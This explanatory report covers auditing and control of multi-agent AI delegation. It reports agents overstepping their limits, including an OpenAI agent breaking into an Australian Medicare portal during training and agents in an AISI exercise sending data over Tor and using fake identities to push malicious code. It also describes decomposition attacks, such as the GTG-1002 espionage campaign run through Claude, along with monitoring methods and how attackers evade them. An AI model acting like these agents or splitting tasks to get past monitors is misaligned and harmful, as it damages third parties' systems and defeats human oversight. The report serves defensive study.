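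Kühlewind and Birkholz propose keeping the actor claim as the cryptographically protected chain and adding a simpler list of participants for tracing. They have not yet specified how to reconcile the two if the records differ. They also write that the user should be the subject of every token, but their sample token has the agent as its subject and contains no actor claim.

### What signatures and logs can prove

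A digital signature shows which key signed a record and whether anyone has changed the record since. The draft adds two optional protections. The first, attestation, is evidence about the system that produced a record, such as which software was running and how it was configured. This evidence ranges from an agent's own signed statement to a check by an outside verifier. The second, a transparency log, is a list whose entries cannot be changed or removed once added. The log issues a receipt for each entry, so a company cannot later deny that the record existed.

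| Attempted deception | Would an auditor detect it? |
|---|---|
| Someone edits a signed record | Yes, because the signature no longer matches |
| A company deletes a registered record | Yes, although the content may be lost if the log held only a code computed from it |
| A company gives two auditors different histories | Yes, if both can read the transparency log |
| An operator secretly replaces the agent's software | Probably, if an outside verifier checks the system, but not from the operator's own statement |
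| An agent records something false | Only if another participant's record contradicts it |
| A service refuses to record what it did | Not from its own records, though a neighbour's may contain a trace |
| All the operators collude | No |

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the architecture does not solve the last two cases or address whether the model behind an agent is aligned. They also warn against relying on a single verifier or transparency log, since an attacker might compromise either. The September version lets each agent keep its own store and exchange records with the agent it is dealing with. This would avoid a separate connection to an outside store, but each company would control the evidence about its own agent.

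Conversation records in the format of Birkholz and colleagues would supply much of the content. It covers messages, the inputs and results of tool calls, system events and, where available, the model's reasoning. Each entry can point to a parent entry, and the operator can sign the whole record.

A record can have a valid signature and still be false. If the booking agent's software logged a €200 charge and then requested €900, exposing the false entry would require the payment company's record. The field that identifies the recording software is also optional in the August version of the format. The claim of "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior" in slides for an IETF session in March 2026 is therefore too strong. In the draft, Birkholz and colleagues make the narrower claim that the records give operators a basis for detecting differences between intended and actual behaviour.

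### When A cannot observe C

The assistant's company has a relationship with the travel agency but perhaps none with the payment company. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind call this the problem of transitive monitoring. Agent A delegates a task to B, which delegates part of it to C. A may be unable to observe C because the two have no contract, because B doesn't want A to know who its supplier is, or because the three use incompatible monitoring systems. The risk grows with the length of the chain. The paper also describes a "zone of indifference" in which an agent carries out any request that doesn't break a clear rule. If every agent in a chain behaves this way, a small misunderstanding at the top can pass all the way down unquestioned.

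Tomašev and colleagues' main remedy is for B to monitor C and send A a signed summary. In their example, B reports that C completed a sub-task with a quality score of 0.87 and used five GPU-hours. A then monitors how well B monitors C. This requires A to trust B's competence and honesty, so they suggest that a third party certify B's monitoring process. A would then rely partly on the certifier, who would examine B's methods but not necessarily each report.

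The arrangement is weakest when B is at fault. In Dana's case, the booking agent could truthfully report that the payment agent completed the charge quickly and without errors. The assistant would learn nothing about the €900, because the mistake was in the booking agent's instruction. Tomašev and colleagues' summary describes how C performed, but an investigator would also need to see what B asked C to do.

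Some of the other suggestions rely on cryptography. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data. The payment company could use one to prove that a charge stayed within the limit it received, while keeping the card details secret. The assistant would not have to trust the payment company's calculation, but it would have to trust that the limit in the proof was Dana's and not a higher one from the booking agent. Other methods let C run a check on encrypted data and send A the result. These protect C's secrets, but the parties have to agree in advance on what to check for.

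Tomašev and colleagues also recommend that each agent pass on only the permissions that a sub-task needs. This would have helped Dana more than any report, because the payment company would have refused the charge if the payment permission had included her €200 limit from the start and no agent in the chain could raise it. The assistant would have to trust the payment company to enforce the limit, but would not have to rely on the booking agent's account of events. As with Hardy's capabilities, however, an agent with a narrow permission can still misuse the access it has, so the booking agent could still have bought a bad ticket for €199.

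Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposal gives the assistant another way to avoid relying on the booking agent, because the payment company would keep its own record of the request. An auditor could read that record directly if the payment company cooperated and the travel agency agreed to reveal which payment company it used.

### The privacy cost of a traceable chain

An audit context that helps an investigator also gives information to every company that receives it. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that it reveals the rough size and structure of a workflow and the identity or pseudonym of every earlier participant. The payment company needs to know whose card to charge, but it could also learn from the context which assistant Dana uses. If several services receive requests with the same identifier, they could combine their records to follow her activity. The records themselves may contain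 her conversations, confidential business information and the agent's reasoning.

One protection is to register only a hash of the conversation, a short code computed from its text. The company keeps the conversation, and an auditor can check a copy against the hash because altering the text produces a different code. Registration still reveals when an interaction took place. The company could also delete the conversation, leaving the auditor with proof that it existed but no way to read it.

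Companies could also replace the list of participants before passing a request to another company. In the May version, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using an opaque identifier that only the originating company can look up. The payment company would see a code instead of the assistant's name. An investigator would have to ask the travel agency where the request came from, then ask the assistant's company who made it. This seems a reasonable default for ordinary purchases, because most transactions never need an investigation. But if one company refuses to answer or has deleted its key, the investigator can't trace the request any further.

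Kühlewind and Birkholz also suggest encrypting identifiers so that only named auditors can read them. An auditor would then not have to ask each company in turn, but the companies would have to agree on the auditor before anything went wrong. Slides from an IETF session in July propose a way to remove a single entry containing personal data from a conversation record while keeping the rest. This protects the person concerned, but the removed entry might be the one that explains the agent's action.

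### Legal duties to keep records

The European Union's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs. According to Birkholz and colleagues' summary, Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and the logs must help identify situations that may create a risk. The requirements for biometric identification systems are more specific and include recording when each use began and ended, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 19 requires companies to keep the logs for at least six months, though the period can be longer for financial services, and authorities can obtain the logs with a reasoned request.

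The EU postponed these duties through an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A company could probably meet the logging duty without keeping a full delegation log, because Birkholz and colleagues' summary of Article 12 includes no requirement to record which agent assigned work to which, or the scope of each assignment. An assistant that books flights probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway. In Dana's case, the stricter rules might come from the payment industry, whose security standard, PCI DSS, requires companies to keep audit logs for 12 months. If she complained after eight months, the payment company might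 still have its record of the €900 charge, but the assistant's company could already have deleted its record of her €200 limit. Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping conversation records for at least 12 months, but note that companies must balance this against their duty to hold as little personal data as possible.

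## Harmful work divided into harmless-looking requests: the 2025 espionage campaign

Kühlewind and Birkholz's audit records would help most when the principal is honest and an agent further along the chain makes a mistake, as with Dana's flight. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered an operation in which the harm came from the principals. A group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude to break into other organisations' networks, and had divided the work so that each agent received a task that looked routine. Researchers call this a decomposition attack, in which someone splits a harmful goal into requests that look harmless individually, then combines the results.

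The main source for the case is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

### How the operators divided the work

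The operators built a framework around Claude Code and connected it to ordinary open-source security tools. A person entered a target, and an orchestrator broke the attack into tasks for sub-agents, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, checking credentials and extracting data. According to Anthropic, each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The operators also posed as employees of cybersecurity firms and falsely told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing.

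People stepped in mainly to approve the next stage. They decided when to move from reconnaissance to a break-in, whether to use stolen credentials, and which data to take. They made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter summary.

Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but does not define the unit. It doesn't seem to be time, because the human share in two of the report's examples would then be only 4 or 5%, taking the midpoints of the ranges given. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The estimate also seems to leave out building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who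 leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part and said it took a lot of human work. Klein thought the operation would have needed a team of about ten without the AI. Claude also claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

The report describes the orchestrator in two ways. In one, Claude itself divides the attack into tasks for its sub-agents. In the other, the operators' software tracks the attack, decides when to start the next phase and combines results from different sessions, while Claude carries out individual technical actions. If Claude wrote the assignments, they passed through Anthropic's servers and the company could read them. But if the operators' software wrote them, the only full record of the delegation was on the attackers' computers, and Anthropic had to reconstruct the plan from the separate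 tasks.

### Single requests and the joined sequence

Anthropic has not published the requests, but its description of the tasks gives some idea of how each request could have looked on its own.

| Task | How one request could look | What the sequence adds |
|---|---|---|
| Scan a network for weaknesses | A routine security check | The group was scanning several organisations in parallel |
| Test credentials | An administrator checking which logins work | The credentials came from a network the agents had just entered |
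| Extract and sort data | A database export | The agents sorted the data by its value as intelligence |
| Write up the results | Project documentation | The files listed stolen credentials and let other operators take over |

In a penetration test, a company pays specialists to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. Such a test could include the first two tasks, but the testers would have little reason to sort the client's data by intelligence value. The third task is therefore the strongest sign in the sequence that the stated purpose was false. The number of targets is weaker evidence, since a large security firm may have many clients.

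Claude kept files that tracked the whole course of an attack, so some of the text that passed through Anthropic's service showed how the seemingly harmless tasks fit together. A monitor that read one of these files would have seen far more than a single task, but it would still have had to decide whether the file described a crime or an authorised test.

Anthropic says that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. It does not name the rule or threshold, but it describes patterns it analysed afterwards. At the peak, the agents made thousands of requests, often several per second (the summary first gave the speed as thousands per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day). They also took in far more data than they wrote, which suggested that they were analysing stolen material and not explaining things to a person. Both patterns are visible only across a sequence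 of requests. After detection, the company spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations.

A later comparison suggests that a list of the group's techniques would not have singled it out either. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, compared with a median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk actors had a comparable profile and several low-risk ones used more than 30 techniques. The group still received the maximum risk score of 100, which Guru and colleagues attribute to its use of an agent to chain the techniques together. The score is weak evidence for that explanation, because it is Anthropic's own and also counts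 the actor's threat profile and the impact of the attack.

### Disagreement over the evidence

Several security specialists objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check its account of the campaign. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as particular tools or server addresses, that let other victims recognise an attack. Without these, defenders could not tell whether the same group had attacked them too, according to *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. Beaumont added that existing products could already detect the techniques the report described. Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs that would verify the campaign, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage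 campaign*.

Klein replied to CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to make them public. This answers part of the complaint about defenders, at least for organisations with those agreements, but it does not let outsiders check the 80 to 90% figure. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but noted that readers still didn't know how the chains of agents worked or how often people had to intervene. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, since its report encourages security teams to use AI for defence.

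Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state-sponsored group with access to private models would choose a closely watched American one, and suggested that the group wanted people to notice. If she is right, Anthropic's detection of this group is little evidence that it could catch one that is trying to hide.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the operating method has since spread and appears among every class of actor the company investigated, from state services to individuals.

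### How often agents refuse divided tasks

Outsiders don't have the GTG-1002 requests, so they cannot judge how harmless each one looked. Controlled experiments avoid this problem because researchers write the harmful goal themselves and know which requests belong to it.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) created 253 harmful office tasks set in a simulated company, such as altering audit records or stealing data. A language model divided each task into an average of six subtasks. The researchers showed these one at a time to three guard models, classifiers trained to recognise unsafe text, which labelled about 97% of the subtasks benign. In a sample of 150, human reviewers agreed with the guard models in 95 to 99% of cases.

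They then gave the tasks to seven agents, both whole and in pieces, clearing the conversation between pieces. Six agents, including ones running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88 to 96% of the whole tasks. When the same tasks arrived in pieces, these agents refused at least one piece in only 5.5 to 16.6% of cases. They fully completed at most 2.8% of the harmful tasks when given them whole and 43 to 68% when given them in pieces. Most failures on the divided tasks were technical errors rather than refusals.

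The effect was smaller with other models and other harms. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models on two harmful goals, one involving phishing and the other an incendiary device. On average, attempts succeeded 18.7% of the time when one message contained all the parts, 26% when the parts came one by one in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a new agent. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful increase. *Magnet* counted an attempt as successful if it earned half the points on a checklist, a threshold the paper calls a convention.

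### What a monitor gains from the earlier requests

An obvious remedy is a monitor that reads the requests together. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, introduced DecomposedHarm, a dataset for testing this idea. Its agent section contains 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones. Each harmful task is divided into 3 to 13 requests, with a median of seven, and people checked the divisions. A label marks the request at which the harmful goal becomes achievable. At each step, the monitor receives all the requests so far and judges whether together they serve a harmful goal. It gets credit if it raises an alarm at or before the labelled request.

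Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) repeated the test under harder conditions in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They used a language model to write the agent's replies and simulate its tools, turning each list of requests into a full conversation. They also marked a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes with the tool call that completes the goal. In one conversation, the window ran from message 25 to 68. An alarm raised before the window interrupts work that is not yet harmful, and one raised after it is too late to prevent the damage.

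The table shows results for monitors running on Gemma 4, an open-weight model, when they were allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. The two result columns may use different alarm thresholds.

| What the monitor reads at each step | What it judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First alarm inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | The action in it | 78% | 33% |
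| Everything so far | The purpose of the tasks together | 96% | 17% |
| Everything so far | The agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes that a model extracts from everything so far | The quotes | 93% | 50% |
| The user's messages and tool results so far (Chen and colleagues' basic prompt) | The probability of a harmful goal | 94% | 14% |

Reading the history cut the share of missed attacks from 22% to between 4 and 7%. The single-message monitor did better than the guard models' results in Kothamasu and colleagues' study would suggest, but its task was easier because it read the agent's own messages, which usually contain some reasoning as well as the tool calls, and was allowed false alarms on 10% of harmless conversations.

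The best-timed cumulative monitor raised its first alarm inside the harm window in only about half of the harmful conversations. Most of the mistimed alarms were early, often on preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves. This partly reflects how the window was defined, because the monitor that judged the purpose of the tasks often flagged the user's message just before the agent committed to anything. A provider trying to stop an espionage campaign would probably prefer such an alarm to one that came after the data had been stolen, but early alarms also interrupt harmless work. The timing figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same conversations they used for scoring. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the share of well-timed alarms fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

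The monitors also flagged some harmful-sounding conversations in which the agent did nothing wrong. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28 to 48% of the conversations on most models.

A monitor designed for divided requests may not detect other kinds of misuse. The monitor that judged the tasks' combined purpose scored 0.52 on prompt injection, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pramod and colleagues had included the injected text both in conversations where the agent obeyed it and in ones where it refused, so a monitor that reacted to the text alone could not tell the two apart. The monitor scored 0.985 when it was given the same history but instructed to judge the agent's current action.

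### The cost of reading everything

A monitor that rereads the whole conversation at every message needs far more computation than one that reads only the latest message. In a conversation of 70 messages of equal length, it would process 2,485 messages in total, about 35 times as many, unless the software could reuse earlier processing. For long tasks, this could be a strong reason to keep a summary instead.

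False alarms may be the larger problem. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, then out of 100,000 conversations, the best cumulative monitor in the table would catch about 96 of the 100 harmful ones but could also flag 9,990 harmless ones. Only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. Before sending alarms to a human reviewer, the provider would need a second check or a stricter threshold, and a stricter threshold would miss more attacks.

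Isak and Dressman propose a kind of memory that uses fewer computing resources. Their detector, Magnet, reads the agent's output in each session once and records which items from a list of harmful components it contains. It keeps only this checklist for each user, and raises an alarm when the user has collected enough components of any listed attack. Each component counts only once, and harmless sessions don't remove it from the checklist.

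They compared Magnet with two other detectors on a balanced set of 336 cases:

| Detector | Attacks found | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95%, calculated from its published scores |

Most of the improvement came simply from joining the sessions. If half of the 336 cases were attacks, as "balanced" suggests, Magnet found five more attacks than the second detector, which is too few to show that its checklist is a better kind of memory. Magnet also can find only attacks whose components an expert has listed in advance.

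### Unrelated requests in between

Real users ask for many things, so the parts of a harmful task may be far apart. Pramod and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues found the harmful goal harder to recognise when random harmless requests separated the parts. Pramod and colleagues included such conversations in their own benchmark.

Isak and Dressman found that adding harmless sessions to a user's history had little effect on any of their three detectors. They claim in their introduction that such sessions weaken the detector that keeps only 20 messages, but their results don't support this. That detector did worse when they filled the history with copies of the messages from a single attack session, because the copies took up places that other parts of the attack needed. In the most extreme condition, the share of attacks it found fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to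 66%. The decline was uneven, though, and the 20-message detector found 71% at one intermediate level. The sample had 100 attacks, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of either method's robustness.

Giving a monitor more of an agent's history is not always enough to catch a divided task. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hills and co-authors in which an agent spread a hidden task over several changes to the same software. Monitors that received more of the history failed to catch it, but one that kept a running record of suspicious activity succeeded.

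### Requests spread over accounts and providers

Every cumulative monitor needs a way to identify which requests belong together. Magnet groups sessions by user ID, and its tests assume that an attacker stays on one account. Kothamasu and colleagues point out that attackers may open several accounts or use different companies' models for different subtasks. GTG-1002 used more than one account, and Anthropic had to connect them during its investigation, which it could do because they were all on its own service. The company acknowledges that it could see only Claude usage, so any work the group gave to another provider's model would be missing from its reconstruction.

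Like Mishra and Sharad's six events, a record of requests can fit two different histories. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same record can come from accounts that secretly combine their answers or from unrelated users, so a better classifier cannot resolve the ambiguity. The paper concludes that providers need another signal or constraint, such as reliable links between identities, a cost for creating new ones, or control over how people use the answers.

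Audit records shared between companies would help only if the orchestrator passed on a common identifier, and attackers who write their own orchestrator have no reason to make it do so.

An account may also belong to someone other than the person using it. In one case that Anthropic reported in September 2026, criminals stole an organisation's API key, the credential that software uses to call a model, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. A log that identified principals by key would record the theft victim as the principal. Grouping requests by key could also mix the criminals' requests with the owner's, and banning the account would cut off a legitimate customer.

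### When the stated purpose is false

If Anthropic had held a complete delegation log for one of GTG-1002's intrusions, the log would have linked each scan and export to a sub-agent, each sub-agent to the orchestrator, and the orchestrator to an account whose user claimed to be testing a client's defences. The scope of every assignment might have matched that claim. Nothing in the log would have looked unauthorised, because the operators themselves had described what they were authorised to do. A digital signature on that description would not have helped, since a signed description can still be false.

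Isak and Dressman therefore recommend tracking what a user has obtained separately from what the user claims to want. They argue that anyone can describe a harmful request as homework, but that a finished product is harder to disguise. This tracking works best when the products a user has collected have few legitimate uses in combination. Security testing is a difficult case because honest testers also look for weaknesses in systems and try to break in. A checklist of components would probably flag many of them along with GTG-1002, and only their purpose and the target's consent would distinguish them from that group.

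A provider can check such a claim by verifying the person who makes it. Anthropic now sends riskier requests that could serve either attack or defence through a verification programme for security professionals, according to Guru and colleagues. The operators would then have to pass a review as real security staff, not just claim to be testers in a prompt. But a verified tester could still direct an agent at a company that had never agreed to a test. To prevent this, the provider would need to get permission for each job directly from the target. The organisations that GTG-1002 attacked could have exposed the false claim at once, because they knew whether they had ordered a test.

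## Legitimate tasks that led to unauthorised actions: the Medicare portal case

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal and opened non-public files while working on a research question. The portal publishes figures about Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme, and the answer should have been in published statistics. OpenAI had set the question itself, and it had no hidden purpose, unlike the requests in the GTG-1002 case, where the operators lied to Claude about what they wanted the work for.

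### From a question about medicines to internal files

According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the breach happened during internal training and evaluation. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company's statement at length. The model was experimental, was not meant for release, and ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The company gives such models research questions on many subjects so that they learn to find and interpret public information. In this case, it asked the model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

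Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November to reconstruct what followed. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to the agency Services Australia, and found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It ran commands, read source code, retrieved internal files and wrote files to the server. OpenAI says it has found no evidence of access to anyone's medical records.

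| Australian Eastern time, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, around 4 to 5 am | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an address where Services Australia receives security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists |

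The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* dates the access to 18 June, US time. OpenAI therefore took about eight weeks to discover the breach and another four to report it. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

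OpenAI said in its email of 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI presumably had the same records of the run on both dates, so it seems to have missed the credential access in its first review.

### Which record exposed the breach

The record of the task would have shown OpenAI as the principal, a model as the agent and a question about public spending as the assignment. All of these were legitimate, so the record could not have alerted anyone to the break-in. Investigators could have used a delegation log to trace the break-in to that question, but only if they already knew it had occurred.

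OpenAI found the Medicare portal case while reviewing records of its agents' past actions, a review it began after the Hugging Face incident in July. Information Age reported that the review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company was checking runs as far back as November 2025.

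OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and called staff to review it urgently. Outsiders can't test that claim from the published accounts. If it is correct, the agent's actions in June were enough to justify an alarm, but OpenAI had no monitor that would have raised one.

A British case from the following month was discovered much faster. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that it had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. On 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project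 and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It later found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The activity dated from 25 to 28 July, so the agents had been misbehaving for longer than the hour AISI took to respond.

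The British alarm came from a record of network traffic, which does not include the assigned task. The alarm worked because Tor traffic was unusual on that system. In the Medicare case, the agent sent its instructions through the portal's public interface, so a monitor that checked only for unusual destinations would probably have recorded an ordinary visit by a research agent to a statistics website.

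### Comparing each action with the task

A more direct safeguard is to compare each action an agent proposes with the task it received, ideally before the action takes effect. This comparison can flag the first unsuitable step, even if the agent has done nothing else. Mishra and Sharad's drift check does not use the request and detects only a widening range of activity.

One way to make the comparison is to give a second language model the assignment and the proposed action, and ask whether the action fits the assignment. The model can work from ordinary language, so nobody has to list the permitted steps in advance. For example, it might flag a table of employees' pay as irrelevant to a sales summary.

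The second model's answer could depend on the exact question it was given. OpenAI says the Medicare agent was trying to find the original figure throughout. If the second model had been asked whether reading the server's source code was *relevant* to the task, it could reasonably have answered yes, because the code might show where the figure was stored. A better question is whether the task *authorised* the agent to enter non-public parts of the server. The second model could still get this wrong, and it might also be vulnerable to prompt injection if it read the same material as the agent.

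The alternative is a set of fixed rules. Before the work starts, someone specifies its purpose, the data agents may use, the operations they may perform, where they may send data, and how many times they may pass the work on. Software then checks each proposed action against these rules. It gives the same answer each time, and persuasive text in a document cannot change it. But the software does not interpret the user's request, so the rules have to be right.

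### Grants that can only narrow

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) applies such rules to agents that delegate to one another. Its gateway can block calls, whereas Mishra and Sharad's system only labels them. The gateway relies on capabilities, which Hardy recommended as a remedy for confused deputies.

When a user assigns a task, a trusted component called the adapter turns it into a root grant. The prototype does this with templates. In a real company, the adapter would combine workflow rules, labels on the company's data and confirmation from the user. The paper writes a grant as G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩, where:

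- *h* is the agent that holds the grant.
- *p* is the purpose.
- *L* is the set of data labels the agent may handle, such as "confidential contract".
- *O* is the set of permitted operations.
- *S* is the set of permitted destinations, which the paper calls sinks.
- *d* is the number of further levels of delegation allowed.
- *r* shows whether someone has revoked the grant.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an orchestrator to summarise a confidential contract, and the orchestrator gives the formatting to a sub-agent. The depths in this table are illustrative.

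| | Orchestrator's root grant | Sub-agent's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarise the contract | Format the summary |
| Data | Confidential contract | Confidential contract |
| Operations | Read, transform, transmit, delegate | Transform, transmit |
| Destinations | The user, internal systems | The user |
| Further delegation | 1 level | None |

The gateway accepts the sub-agent's grant only if its purpose falls within the orchestrator's purpose, its data, operations and destinations are subsets of the orchestrator's, and its depth is smaller:

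L_child ⊆ L_parent, O_child ⊆ O_parent, S_child ⊆ S_parent, d_child < d_parent

Each agent can pass on only destinations in its own grant, so every later agent's destinations must appear in the root grant. Depth falls at each delegation and cannot go below zero, so a root grant with a depth of 2 allows a chain of at most two delegations.

Without the narrowing rule, a sub-agent could get around its limits by creating a helper. If the contract contained an instruction to send its clauses to an outside address, the gateway would stop the formatting agent from sending them. But if that agent could create a second agent with permission to use the address, the second agent would pass the check. The gateway therefore rejects the wider grant when an agent requests it, before any data moves.

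For every action, the gateway checks six conditions:

1. The agent proposing the action holds the grant.
2. The action's purpose falls within the grant's purpose.
3. The grant includes the operation.
4. The grant covers every label on the data.
5. The grant includes the destination.
6. Neither this grant nor any grant above it has been revoked.

All six conditions must hold. The formatting agent holds a valid grant and has permission to transmit confidential contract text, so its attempt to send the clauses to the outside address fails only the fifth condition. The gateway blocks the attempt and records why. If the user cancels the task, the sixth condition stops any sub-agent that starts late with an old permission.

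These records would form a delegation log that includes the scope of each assignment. In the earlier customer table example, agent 4's grant would cover only support tickets, so agent 4 could not pass on permission to export the table. But agent 7 might still hold a valid grant from another export task, and the gateway would then depend on agent 7 to use the right grant.

### What the tests measured

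Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the gateway on five office tasks involving emails, calendars, contracts, code reviews and customer notes. They placed harmful instructions in tool results, shared memory or messages between agents. Each instruction called for one of three violations: sending data outside, creating a wider grant, or acting after a cancellation. This gave 45 attacks, each paired with a legitimate action that the task required.

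When the grants were correct, the gateway blocked all 45 attacks and none of the legitimate actions. Tran-Truong and colleagues present this only as a check that the software follows its specification, because every attack broke a rule the software was built to enforce. They also ran the gateway on 517,401 emails from the failed energy company Enron, again without errors. This shows that the software can handle many messages, but not that it can interpret their content, since it reads only their labels.

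The next test used two small open models. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and the gateway blocked every one. The strongest current models might obey such instructions less often, but the gateway's decision would be the same for any model that proposed the same action.

In a longer test, agents exchanged messages and could revise their plans after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the gateway and in 9 with it, and all 45 legitimate runs finished. The nine leaks occurred in the nine attacked code reviews, so the gateway prevented no leaks in that task, though it prevented all of them in the other four.

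The code reviewer had permission to post a comment that people outside the company could read. The gateway checks where a message goes but not what it says, so if it permits a harmless comment, it must also permit one that contains a secret when the agent, purpose, operation, labels and destination are the same. This argument is the paper's main formal result, and it applies to any check that ignores content. In a larger set of attacks on three other tasks with publicly visible destinations, 36 of 84 succeeded.

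Labels could in principle prevent some of these leaks, but the paper is inconsistent about who controls them. In its design, the company's data systems attach the labels and agents cannot remove them. In one set of attacks, however, the gateway accepts whatever labels the agent declares, so an agent can present secret data as unlabelled.

Tran-Truong and colleagues also tested a monitor that read each message and blocked any that contained the secret. It stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of five legitimate actions, because those tasks required the agent to send confidential material to the user or to an internal system.

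In the main comparisons, a plain list of permitted destinations allowed as many leaks as DelegateGuard did. In all ten further cases, DelegateGuard blocked actions that the list allowed. In five of these, an agent continued after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five, an agent sent the wrong data to a permitted destination.

The adapter's mistakes mattered more than the difference between these two systems. Tran-Truong and colleagues kept the gateway the same and changed only the output of the adapter:

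| Mistake | Attacks that succeeded, of 45 | Legitimate actions blocked, of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One unnecessary outside destination | 30 | 0 |
| Permission to transmit left out | 0 | 45 |
| Data label that does not match the grant | 0 | 45 |
| Purpose too broad | 0 | 45 |
| One unnecessary operation | 0 | 0 |

The result for a broad purpose is odd, because a broader purpose should permit more actions. The prototype compares purposes as text, so the broad label may not have matched the start of the more specific ones.

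The claim of no false blocks therefore depends on correct grants, and the paper does not measure how often companies would write them correctly. Each test task also had one legitimate destination that the researchers knew in advance, whereas the Medicare agent had to find out which website held the figure as part of its task.

### Permitted commands from a redirected agent

A company that checks only an agent's credentials can miss a change in the agent's task. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) describes this problem in high-performance computing, where many researchers share a large cluster of computers. An agent that helps a researcher usually works through that person's account.

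Suppose a researcher with access to projects A and B asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed. The agent has to read the job's log, where an attacker has hidden an instruction to open files from project B. If the agent follows the instruction, the operating system lets it read the files because the researcher is allowed to. The security log records an authenticated user opening permitted files, just as it would if the researcher had asked for them. Li calls such an agent a "hijacked authorized agent".

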